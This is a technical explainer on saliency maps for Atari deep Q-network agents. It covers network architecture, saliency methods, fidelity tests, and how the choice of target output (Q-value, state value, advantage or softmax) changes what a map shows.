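# Saliency maps for Q-value networks in Atari agents: which image-classifier methods transfer and which fail

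## Atari Q-networks and saliency maps

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a video game by estimating how much reward will follow each possible action. A saliency map is an image that shows how much each pixel of a network's input affects its output. Researchers devised saliency maps for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "car". Around 2015 they began applying them to Q-networks, mostly on Atari 2600 games, to find out which parts of the screen affect an agent's play, such as the ball, an enemy, the score display, or something no human player would think of using.

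Saliency-map code for image classifiers needs little change to run on Atari Q-networks, because both kinds of network turn an image into a short list of numbers. A classifier's numbers score the image itself, so a person can check them by looking at it. A Q-value instead predicts the reward the agent will collect over the rest of the game if it takes a given action.

### What a deep Q-network computes

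*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the DQN and tested it on seven games run in a software emulator of the Atari console. The agent receives only the screen image, the reward (the change in the game score), a signal when the game ends and the set of legal joystick actions.

A raw Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues convert it to greyscale, shrink it and crop it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. A single frame does not show motion, so a still from Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The network therefore receives the last four processed frames. This frame stack is an array of 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers, and represents the state, s. A saliency map for a DQN must either score the four frames separately or merge them, a choice that does not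 arise with single photographs.

For each action a, the network outputs one number, the Q-value Q(s,a), which estimates the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

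Some earlier designs took the action as an input and ran the network once per action. Mnih and colleagues instead gave each action its own output unit, so a single pass computes all the Q-values. The number of outputs ranges from 4 to 18 depending on the game. A saliency map shows how one number, the target output, depends on the pixels, and any of these Q-values can be the target.

The agent plays by taking the action with the highest Q-value. During training it sometimes takes a random action instead, so that it keeps trying actions whose current Q-values are low. Mnih and colleagues lowered the probability of a random action from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

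Nobody labels the frames with correct Q-values. The training target comes from the Bellman equation, which states that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next. For a recorded step in which the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the target is

y = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′,

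or simply y = r if the game ended there. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between y and Q(s,a). The recorded steps come in random order from a large memory of past play, because consecutive frames resemble each other too closely to make good training data.

The network's own estimate is part of its target, y, so the target changes as the network learns. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) describes how later DQNs stabilize the target by computing it with a second copy of the network, which they refresh only after a fixed number of updates. A Q-value can still be badly wrong. Its saliency map shows what the estimate depends on, which may not be what the game's actual future rewards depend on.

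The scale of Q-values also varies between agents. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so their Q-values estimate a discounted count of scoring events rather than points. Other researchers preserve differences in reward size, so a Q-value of 5 can mean different things in different studies.

### The standard network, layer by layer

The 2013 network was small, with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units. Most later work uses the larger version that Mnih's group published in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reuses it unchanged, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still prints it as the model code for Atari.

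A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, moving each by a fixed number of positions (the stride) at a time. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Its width is the input width minus the filter width, divided by the stride, plus one. For the first layer, this is (84 − 8) / 4 + 1 = 20.

| Layer | Filters | Output | Screen area behind one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
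| Input | none | 84 × 84 × 4 | 1 × 1 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8 × 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 20 × 20 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36 × 36 |
| Fully connected | none | 512 | whole screen |
| Output | none | one Q-value per action | whole screen |

The last column gives the receptive field, which *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of a Minecraft agent, defines as the region of the input image that affects a particular feature. Each layer widens the field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of all earlier strides, which gives widths of 8, 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 and 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels. A map that starts from the final 7 × 7 grid has 49 positions. Neighbouring units in that grid have receptive fields only 8 pixels apart, so the fields overlap heavily, and each covers about 18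 per cent of the screen.

That is coarse for games in which tiny objects matter. Zahavy and colleagues give the example of Seaquest, where a few pixels show whether the player's submarine has picked up a diver. Surfacing refills the air supply, but costs a life if the submarine has no diver on board. The network has no pooling layers, which many classifiers use to discard exact positions. Zahavy and colleagues link this to the fact that two similar screens can be many moves apart in the game.

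A rectifier (ReLU) follows every layer except the last, passing on positive values and setting negative ones to zero. Some saliency methods work by changing how signals travel back through the rectifiers. The output layer has neither a rectifier nor a softmax, the function a classifier uses to turn its scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Q-values can therefore be negative, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

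About 95 per cent of the network's weights connect the 7 × 7 × 64 values to the 512 units. Each grid position has its own weights among these connections, so the same feature can raise a Q-value in one corner of the screen and lower it in another.

### Saliency maps and how to make them

For a classifier, the target output is usually the score of one class, and a saliency map is meant to show which pixels mattered to that score. The methods define "mattered" differently.

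- Gradient maps use the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A pixel matters if a tiny change in its brightness would move the score a lot.
- Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation change the backward pass, the layer-by-layer calculation from the output back to the pixels that normally yields the gradient. A pixel matters if the altered calculation assigns it a large value.
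- Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional grid, usually the last one. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the maps up and stretches the result over the image. A region matters if features that raise the class score are strongly active there.
- Perturbation methods cover, blur or otherwise alter part of the image and run the network again. A region matters if the class score changes when it is altered.
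- Optimised masks replace the sliding patch with a search. Gradient descent looks for a mask of values from 0 to 1 that, for instance, destroys the class score while removing as little of the image as possible. A region matters if the mask has to remove it.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) points out that perturbation needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent, including one whose weights are unavailable. But it requires choosing a reference value, the black, grey, blur or noise that replaces a removed pixel. Optimised masks need both a reference value and gradients.

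All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a trained network without changing it. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) contrasts them with built-in saliency, which comes from an attention layer inside the agent. This layer learns a weight for each position in a convolutional grid and multiplies the features at that position by the weight. The weights also serve as the saliency map. In the paper's main design, the attention layer sits between the convolutional and fully connected layers and makes the network about 9 per cent larger.

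An attention map describes the network that contains the attention layer, so it cannot explain a DQN trained without one. Some researchers build an attention layer into the agent but still use a post-hoc method to produce the saliency map. Nikulin and colleagues list one such agent with gradient maps and another with Grad-CAM.

### Fidelity and three ways to test it

A saliency map can look sensible and still be wrong. Viewers will tend to believe a map that highlights the ball in Breakout, because people watch the ball when they play. What they need is fidelity, meaning that the pixels the map ranks highest should be the ones the network relies on most. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies may measure only how convincing a map looks. Nikulin and colleagues compare their attention maps with human eye movements, which has a similar limit because it measures how closely a map matches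 where people look.

Saliency maps can be checked more directly for image classifiers than they usually are for game-playing agents. With a classifier, researchers can plant an artificial feature in the training images that the model must use to get every answer right, then see whether the map highlights it. Huber and colleagues doubt that this check carries over to game-playing agents, which have no ready-made dataset to manipulate and do not classify what is in the image.

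The weight-randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and draws a new map after each layer. If the maps depend on what the network learned, they should differ strongly from the original. A method fails the test if its maps hardly change, but one that passes may still rank the pixels badly.

An insertion test starts with every pixel set to the reference value and restores the original pixels in the map's order of importance, most important first. Huber and colleagues restore 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen, and record the network's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve.

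The deletion test, also known as input degradation, works in the opposite direction. It starts from the intact image and removes the most important pixels first, and the output should fall quickly. Huber and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because it too closely resembles how perturbation methods make their maps. A variant of either test lets the agent play on the altered frames and records the game score instead of the network's output.

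The insertion and deletion tests also have the problem of choosing a reference value. On an Atari screen with a black background, painting an enemy black erases it, while random noise produces an image unlike any the network was trained on. Huber and colleagues run their insertion test with both black and random noise.

### Agents that output a policy

Much of the saliency research on Atari used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), its close relative A2C, or PPO (proximal policy optimisation) rather than Q-networks. These algorithms directly train a policy, which chooses the agent's actions. A DQN approximates the Q-function, whereas A3C jointly learns a policy and a value function (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

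The difference is in the last layer. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses essentially the same convolutional network for all its algorithms, but A2C has an additional output for the state value, V(s), which is the estimated future reward from state s whatever the next action. PPO agents also have this output. Nikulin and colleagues report 1,686,693 parameters for their PPO baseline. The standard layers give exactly that total with five outputs, enough for four actions and one state value.

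These agents output a preference for each action, and a softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. Adding 5 to every preference leaves those probabilities unchanged, but the same change to a network's Q-values would mean a much higher predicted return, even though the network would still choose the same action.

Suppose an enemy is about to destroy the agent's ship whatever the agent does. Hiding the enemy from the input should raise every Q-value in a well-trained DQN, so a saliency map of the highest Q-value will highlight the enemy. In an A3C agent, hiding the enemy may change only the state value and leave the action preferences the same. The two agents' maps of the action outputs would then disagree, but both could be correct, because a Q-value combines the value of the state with how good the action is relative to the others.

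Studies of policy agents can map the policy and the state value separately without extra work, because these agents have an output for each. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which blurs parts of the screen for A3C agents, draws one map for the policy in blue and another for the state value in red. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) takes separate gradients for the value and the policy. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) applies Grad-CAM to the policy output. The standard DQN, which Zahavy et al. and Huber et al. examined, does not have these separate outputs.

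Some Q-learning agents also differ from the standard output layer design. According to the *Atari Model Zoo*, Ape-X splits its fully connected part into two streams, and Rainbow uses many outputs to represent a distribution of possible returns, so researchers must first compute the number they want a saliency map to explain.

Findings from policy agents carry over safely to Q-networks only if they depend on the architecture alone. For example, a Grad-CAM map from the last of the standard convolutional layers has 49 cells, whichever algorithm trained the agent. A map's fidelity also depends on the learned weights and the target output, so a fidelity test result for an A3C or PPO agent is only a reason to run the same test on a DQN.

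## Which output to explain: action value, state value or preference between actions

An image classifier's score for "dog" means little by itself because the softmax uses only the differences between scores. A score of 8 favours "dog" if the other labels score 2, but not if "cat" scores 12. A Q-value is meaningful by itself, but it combines the value of the state with the merit of the action, and most questions about an agent concern only one of these.

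Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that training only loosely constrains a single class score. If the same function of the image, g(x), is added to every score of a trained classifier, the softmax cancels it. The probabilities and training loss are unchanged, but the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be almost any function, gradient maps of the raw scores could show almost any pattern without changing the classifier's predictions. According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), two ordinary training runs could also produce networks that agree on the probabilities around an image but have very different gradients before the softmax.

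In a Q-network, adding the same amount to every Q-value would make the predicted rewards wrong, and further training would correct them. The part that all the Q-values share therefore reflects something the network has learned about the game. A saliency map of that part is not arbitrary, as it might be for a classifier, but it may have nothing to do with why the agent moved left.

### State value and advantage in one number

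The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, so

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a).

Taking the derivative with respect to the pixels gives

∇Q(s,a) = ∇V(s) + ∇A(s,a).

V(s) does not depend on the action, so ∇V(s) appears unchanged in the gradient map of every action. Subtracting one action's map from another's removes ∇V(s) and leaves only the difference between their advantage gradients. If the advantages vary little as the pixels change, the maps for "left", "right" and "fire" will look almost identical, and none will explain why the agent chose one action over the others. Perturbation maps have the same problem, because erasing an object changes Q(s,a) by the change in V(s) plus the change in A(s,a).

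The state value can be far larger than the differences between actions. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) measured both on Seaquest with a double DQN, a DQN variant that corrects overestimated Q-values. Across the states the agent visited, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions was about 0.04. Hiding a part of the image that lowers every Q-value by 1 per cent would therefore lower the chosen action's Q-value by about 0.15, nearly four times the average gap, without changing the agent's choice. Wang and colleagues also warn that when gaps are this small, a little noise in training can reorder the actions.

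They built the split into the network itself. After the convolutional layers, their dueling network has two separate streams of fully connected layers. One stream outputs a single number for the state value, and the other outputs one advantage per action. Simply adding the two does not work well, because raising V by 5 and lowering every advantage by 5 gives the same Q-values, so nothing in the training target determines which stream should hold what. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the mean advantage:

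Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (1/n) · Σ A(s,a′), with the sum over all n actions a′.

Averaging both sides over the actions shows that V(s) in this formula equals the mean of the Q-values. For an agent that always takes the best action, the state value should be the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues also give a version that subtracts the maximum advantage, which makes V(s) equal the highest Q-value, but they chose the mean because it makes training more stable.

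The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate advantages in a network without the two streams. Huber and colleagues do this for standard DQNs by subtracting the mean Q-value from the action's Q-value. This takes one extra line of code and no retraining.

The textbook advantage is an action's Q-value minus the state value V(s). If V(s) is the highest Q-value, the chosen action's advantage is zero in every state, so its gradient is zero at every pixel and the map is blank. A gradient map of the highest Q-value is also then a gradient map of the state value, even if the researcher drew it to explain the action. Subtracting the mean Q-value over all actions instead of V(s) avoids both problems, and in the rest of this section "advantage" as a target output means this difference.

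In a trained dueling network, the value and advantage streams can depend on quite different pixels. In the driving game Enduro, Wang and colleagues found that the value stream responded to the horizon and the score, while the advantage stream responded to cars directly ahead.

### An example with three actions

In an invented game, the Q-values for left, right and wait are 10.0, 10.4 and 9.9, so the agent goes right. A researcher erases one object at a time to see which ones matter.

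Erasing the score display lowers every Q-value by 3.0, to 7.0, 7.4 and 6.9. The agent still goes right, and the Q-value of "right" still exceeds the mean by 0.3.

Erasing the ball changes the Q-values to 10.2, 9.9 and 10.1. The Q-value of "right" falls by only 0.5, but its lead over the mean Q-value drops from 0.3 to −0.17, and the agent now goes left. A map of the raw Q-value would give the score display six times the saliency of the ball, although only erasing the ball changes the agent's move.

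Scoring all the actions together makes this worse. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* scores a screen region as half the sum of the squared changes in an A3C agent's action outputs, and Huber and colleagues applied the same formula to the Q-values of DQNs. In the example, the formula gives 13.5 for the score display and 0.165 for the ball, so squaring widens the ratio between them from 6 to about 80.

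The raw Q-value can also miss an object that affects the agent's move. Suppose an enemy makes waiting dangerous, and erasing it gives Q-values of 10.0, 10.4 and 11.0. The Q-value of "right" stays the same, so its map would not highlight the enemy, even though the agent would now wait.

The table follows five possible targets through the three erasures. Except for the state value, each number describes the action "right".

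| Target output | Question | Intact frame | Score erased | Ball erased | Enemy erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | What does the predicted reward after going right depend on? | 10.4 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| State value (highest Q-value) | What makes this situation good or bad? | 10.4 | 7.4 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Advantage (lead over the mean) | Why is right better than the average action? | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
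| Lead over the best other action | Why right and not the nearest alternative? | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Softmax of the Q-values | How strongly do the Q-values favour right, at this reward scale? | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Huber and colleagues ran five saliency methods on a Pac-Man DQN and found that four of them often highlighted the score display. The fifth, SARFA, which compares softmaxed Q-values, did not highlight it in any of the maps they inspected. The score is a good indication of how the game is going, but a player does not need it to choose the next move.

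*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SARFA, makes the case with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so maps based on the change in the Q-value or the state value mark it as important. The paper's Atari examples use the pre-trained policy networks from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, so Huber and colleagues' work on DQNs is better evidence for Q-values.

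Puri and colleagues also consider a black pawn that plays a similar role to the enemy in the example above. Removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen move. They call the pawn irrelevant to the chosen move, and SARFA gives such features a low score. That is reasonable if the question is why the chosen move is good. But someone who asks why the engine rejected the other bishop move would want to see the pawn, because it makes that move worse.

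### Choosing a target for the question

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs that each give a direction and a distance. The direction explains why the car turns right. The distance does not affect the turn, but it helps to predict how long the trip will take, much as the score display helps a DQN to predict future reward. At the first junction both roads are equally long, so the sign changes the car's behaviour without changing the outcome.

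Q-values and state values are the agent's predictions, while the advantage, the lead over the best other action and the softmax concern how it chooses between actions. A saliency map for any of these five outputs does not explain the agent's score, because erasing an object from one frame and recomputing the Q-values does not show what the agent would score if it played without that object.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, concludes that attributing a value function to features of the state has no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance. For a DQN, this is true only of the part of the Q-value that all actions share. The advantage part does affect behaviour, because a DQN chooses its actions directly from its Q-values.

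The three behaviour targets differ in how they treat the actions the agent didn't take. The lead over the mean counts them all equally, including terrible ones. Suppose that, in a game with 18 actions, erasing an object lowers the value of one hopeless action by 9 points. The mean falls by 0.5, so the chosen action's lead rises by 0.5. That is slightly more than the ball's effect in the example, although the choice was never in doubt.

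Explaining the chosen action's lead over the best other action excludes hopeless alternatives, but it can also exclude one that is about to become attractive. A gradient map of this lead compares "right" with "left", the runner-up in the intact frame. The enemy affects only the Q-value of "wait", so it doesn't show up on the gradient map. It does show up on a perturbation map, provided the code selects the best alternative again after each erasure. When the top two actions do nearly the same thing in the game, the difference between their Q-values may be mostly estimation error, and the map may mostly reflect that error.

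Experiments on classifiers suggest that the choice of target matters. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared four targets: the raw class score, the score minus the mean of the other classes, the score minus the runner-up's, and the score minus a softmax-weighted average of the others. On nine networks trained on ImageNet, they shifted the pixels slightly in the direction each gradient map indicated. Following the raw or mean-subtracted gradients raised the class score, while following the other two raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, which depend on how the class's score compares with the others.

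Eriksson and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM maps for a network that identifies 200 bird species, using images in which a second species was a serious candidate. The raw-score maps for the top two species looked much alike, while the softmax-weighted maps were nearly complementary. They then kept only the regions that supported the second species and blurred the rest. Its probability relative to the top species rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when they chose the regions with the raw-score map, and to 0.76 when they used the weighted map.

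Subtracting the mean barely changed the bird maps, which Eriksson and colleagues attribute to the tiny weight each of the other species receives. This result probably does not apply to Atari, because the state value is part of every Q-value. The mean therefore contains the full state value however many actions there are, and subtracting the mean removes it completely.

Existing saliency methods can explain a preference between two actions. Gradients and simple differences are additive, so a researcher can make one map per action and subtract one map from the other. The subtraction has to come before any step that discards the sign, such as taking absolute values, or the part shared by both maps will not cancel.

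Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a map for the chosen action cannot explain why the agent preferred it to the others. For DQN agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout, they make a map for every action and label each part of the screen with the action it supports most. In the three-action example, the ball adds 0.5 to "right" and takes 0.2 from each of the others, so its label is "right". The score display adds 3.0 to all three, so it favours none of them. Picking the largest contribution removes the state value without any subtraction. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) compares actions while optimising its masks, by training the mask for the chosen action to differ from the masks for other actions.

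### Softmax and the scale of rewards

Puri and colleagues turn Q-values into relative preferences with a softmax:

P(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), with the sum over all actions b.

Adding a constant c to every Q-value multiplies the top and the bottom by exp(c), which cancels. That is why erasing the score display leaves "right" at 0.44 in the table. The gradient shows the same thing:

∇P(s,a) = P(s,a) · (∇Q(s,a) − Σ P(s,b) · ∇Q(s,b)).

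The weights P(s,b) sum to 1, so the two ∇V(s) terms cancel. Actions with Q-values close to the best get the most weight, which avoids some of the problems with hopeless actions.

But a DQN never uses this softmax. A classifier learns its scores through the softmax, so the size of the differences between them reflects its confidence. A DQN instead learns to predict reward, in whatever units the researcher chose. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so 0.44 is not the probability that it goes right.

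If every reward in the game were multiplied by ten, the best strategy would stay the same and the correct Q-values would be ten times as large, at 100, 104 and 99. The softmax probability of "right" would rise from 0.44 to about 0.98. Erasing the ball would lower it to about 0.04, so the ball's measured effect would grow from 0.16 to 0.94 even though the agent would play the same way. The score display would still have no effect.

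If rewards were a hundred times their original size, the probability of "right" would be so close to 1 that its gradient would practically vanish, and a gradient map would be blank or full of rounding errors. When the gaps between action values are very small, the softmax gives every action nearly the same probability. Seaquest has 18 actions, and if the other 17 were all valued 0.04 below the best, the best would have a probability of 0.058, compared with 0.056 for an even split. The softmax map then resembles a map of the best action's lead over the mean. When the gaps are large, the softmax map depends almost entirely on the top two actions and resembles a map of the best action's lead over the second-best.

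Studies differ in their reward scales. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards, while Huber and colleagues used the change in game score, scaled so that the smallest possible reward is 1. The same softmax code will therefore produce sharper preferences for some agents than for others. Dividing the Q-values by a fixed number before the softmax can compensate for this, but the researcher has to choose the number, and readers need to know it to compare the maps.

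### Range, delay and missing labels

A fall of 0.5 is always large for a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, but Q-values have no such limits. Huber and colleagues saw Q-values of around 1 in some states of their Pac-Man agent and around 50 in others. A fall of 0.5 is half the predicted reward in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. If each map has its own colour scale, a negligible effect in one frame can look as strong as a decisive one in another. A single colour scale for the whole game may instead leave the low-value frames almost blank.

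Dividing each change by the original Q-value helps unless that value is near zero or negative. Negative Q-values are normal in a game such as Pong, where the opponent can score and the chosen action may be only the least bad one. Huber and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to rescale their insertion tests so that every curve ran from 0, for the fully obscured frame, to 1, for the original. Their agents sometimes assigned the obscured frame the higher value, which inverted the curve. They instead divided Q-values by the value for the original frame and left the advantages unscaled.

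Rewards also come late, and discounting shrinks them slowly, so an object that will matter only much later can make a large difference to a Q-value now. Chen and colleagues noticed that distant food and ghosts in Pac-Man could receive very high scores, and they give such objects less weight because the agent cannot reach them for many steps. This suits their goal of reconstructing the next move, but it would be a mistake for a map of the raw Q-value, since distant food may be part of the reward the network predicts. Huber and colleagues add that the delayed reward behind a decision may not be visible in the current frame, in which case no map of that frame can show it.

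In photographs, people can draw a box around the dog and check whether the map for "dog" falls inside it. Atari frames have no such labels. The closest equivalent is in chess, where Puri and colleagues had three experts mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. Like the comparison with eye movements, this measures agreement with people, not fidelity. Even an expert could not label a Pac-Man frame without knowing which output the map explains, because the score display should be marked for the state value but not for the choice of move.

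## Plain pixel gradients

The simplest saliency map for a Q-network is the gradient of a Q-value with respect to the pixels. Training already computes gradients of the Q-values with respect to the weights. Computing the map means holding the weights fixed and extending the backward pass to the input. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critique of saliency maps in reinforcement learning, calls this Jacobian saliency, after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives.

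### From a Q-value to a picture

The researcher first picks the target output, usually the Q-value of the action the agent chose. One forward pass computes it, and one backward pass computes its derivative with respect to each of the 28,224 numbers in the frame stack:

g(i,t) = ∂Q(s,a) / ∂s(i,t),

where i is the pixel's position and t is the frame. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a gradient of 0.5 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 would raise the Q-value by about 0.005. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which draws such a map for a double DQN, describes the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need to change the least to affect the Q-value.

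The next choice is whether to keep the gradients' signs or take absolute values. A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel would raise the Q-value. For a white enemy on a black background, that would mean a more visible enemy is better for the agent, but for a black enemy on white it would mean the opposite. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found the same ambiguity in image classifiers in *SmoothGrad*. Absolute values gave them clearer maps of photographs, where an object can be lighter or darker than its surroundings, while signs were useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Atari games with black backgrounds are more like the digits, so taking absolute values there discards information about whether an object raises or lowers the Q-value.

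A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and they can make everything else on the map look black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives about 71 pixels on an 84 by 84 frame the same maximum brightness. The ball in Breakout covers only a few pixels, so after capping it may look no more important than dozens of stray pixels.

Finally, the four frames have to become one picture. The table shows invented gradients for three pixels in a game with a moving ball.

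| Pixel | Oldest frame | Third-latest | Second-latest | Latest | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's current position | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ball's previous position | 0 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score display | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The signed sum gives the ball's current position a score of zero, although that pixel has the largest gradients in the table. A network detects motion by comparing frames, which tends to produce gradients of opposite sign that cancel when summed. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, saw this pattern in guided backpropagation maps of a dueling double DQN trained on Breakout. The latest frame had the most positive gradients and the oldest frame the most negative. To avoid the cancellation, they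 normally showed the map for the latest frame only.

Using only the latest frame's gradient gives the ball's previous position a score of zero, so a viewer cannot tell that the network uses the ball's path. Summing the absolute gradients over all four frames keeps both positions, but it hides which frame each came from and adds up the noise from every frame.

The signed sum correctly gives the effect of brightening a pixel by the same small amount in all four frames, which suits parts of the screen that stay still, such as the score display. Showing the four maps side by side preserves each frame's gradients, but the viewer must compare four pictures at every step of the game.

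### The first maps of Q-networks

The Enduro result mentioned earlier came from gradient maps. They showed a dueling network's value stream responding to the horizon and the score, and its advantage stream responding to cars directly ahead. Wang and colleagues took the absolute gradients of the state value and the highest advantage, then overlaid each map in red on the greyscale game screen. In their published example, the advantage map was faint on an open road but marked a car immediately ahead. They concluded that the advantage stream had learned to respond to the screen only when the choice of action matters.

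That reading is reasonable, since steering makes little difference on an empty road. But they did not test it, for example by erasing the car and checking whether the advantages changed more than the state value.

Another problem is that Wang and colleagues differentiated the advantage stream's own output, but the network subtracts the mean advantage before it computes the Q-values. The map therefore includes anything the stream adds equally to every action, even though the subtraction keeps it from affecting any Q-value. Subtracting the mean before taking the gradient would fix this.

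Zahavy and colleagues applied gradient maps to standard DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. Their Seaquest example has three frames with a diver the agent could rescue. In the first, the map highlights the diver and the agent shoots at it. In the second, the map highlights both a diver and an enemy, and in the third it does not highlight the diver. They concluded that the agent sometimes treats a diver as an enemy. The map shows only that the diver's pixels affect the network's value estimate. They inferred the rest from watching the agent shoot, but an agent that fired at anything level with its submarine would also shoot at the diver.

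Zahavy and colleagues' best-known claim is that DQNs base their estimates on the score display. Breakout has two screens of bricks worth 448 points each, and the best networks at the time scored around 450, so they cleared the first screen and then earned almost nothing. The second screen differs from the first only in the score shown at the top. The researchers suspected that the networks had overfitted to the score pixels and failed when the same bricks appeared with an unfamiliar score. Their gradient maps of several games highlighted the score, which they took as support for their claim.

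The maps support only part of this explanation, because a Q-value can depend on the score without the agent playing any worse. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that cannot see the score but did not train one. A quicker test would be to paste a familiar score into frames from the second screen and see whether the agent starts hitting bricks again.

### Why the maps are noisy

Researchers have mostly found plain gradients disappointing on Atari agents. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) compared a gradient map with an object-based map for a double DQN playing Ms. Pac-Man. Judged by eye, the gradient map showed only a "vague region" of interest. Rosynski and colleagues tested dueling double DQNs and A3C agents on Breakout and Seaquest. They called plain gradients "only very poorly suited" for debugging because noise often mixed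 with the important features.

Some structure was still visible, though this was also judged by eye. In Breakout, the dueling agent's map marked the part of the wall where the ball was about to break through. In Seaquest, the advantage map was slightly stronger on the submarine and the value map on the oxygen bar.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which studied A3C agents, suggests why gradient maps are hard to interpret. A gradient describes the pixel change that would raise the output fastest, but that change may have no physical meaning in the game, and following it tends to lead away from realistic images. The paper blurs small regions instead, and hypothesises that its maps are easier to interpret because a blur is a more meaningful change. This objection to gradients also applies to Q-networks, since it does not depend on how the agent was trained.

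When objects in an Atari game appear, move or vanish, many pixels change at once and by large amounts. A single pixel almost never gets 1 per cent brighter by itself. Suppose a white enemy covers 20 pixels on a black background, and their gradients alternate between +0.5 and −0.5. The enemy will be bright on a map of absolute values, but its gradients cancel, so they predict that erasing it would not change the Q-value. If another white object's 20 pixels all have a gradient of 0.05, it will be ten times dimmer on the map, but the gradients predict that erasing it would lower the Q-value by 1. Both predictions assume that the gradients stay constant as the pixels go from white to black.

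Parts of the screen that never change are another source of noise. If a wall looks the same in every frame, training provides no evidence of what the Q-value should be for a brighter wall. But the convolutional filters that detect moving objects also pass over the wall, so its pixels usually have a nonzero gradient. The map can then highlight a wall that has never affected the agent's play.

The gradient is also unstable. Each rectified unit is either on or off, and the gradient jumps whenever one switches. The standard DQN has 21,632 of these units, so even a slight change to the image can switch some of them. When Smilkov and colleagues added imperceptible noise to an image classifier's input, the classifier still gave the right answer, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially.

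The first layer of a DQN makes the saliency map grainier. Its filters move four pixels at a time, so neighbouring pixels often fall under the same filter positions but are multiplied by different weights. Unless the learned filters are smooth, the gradient can vary sharply within an object of a single colour.

Differentiating with respect to the game's own variables could rule out impossible changes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the console in software that reproduces the screens of 64 games exactly and provides approximate derivatives of the screen with respect to the console's memory. Combining these with a DQN's pixel gradients could show how the Q-value depends on, for example, the byte that stores an enemy's position. The paper demonstrates its derivatives on the path from the joystick to the screen, not on a Q-value. The derivatives are approximate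 because they come from a smoothed version of the program, whose original values change in whole steps.

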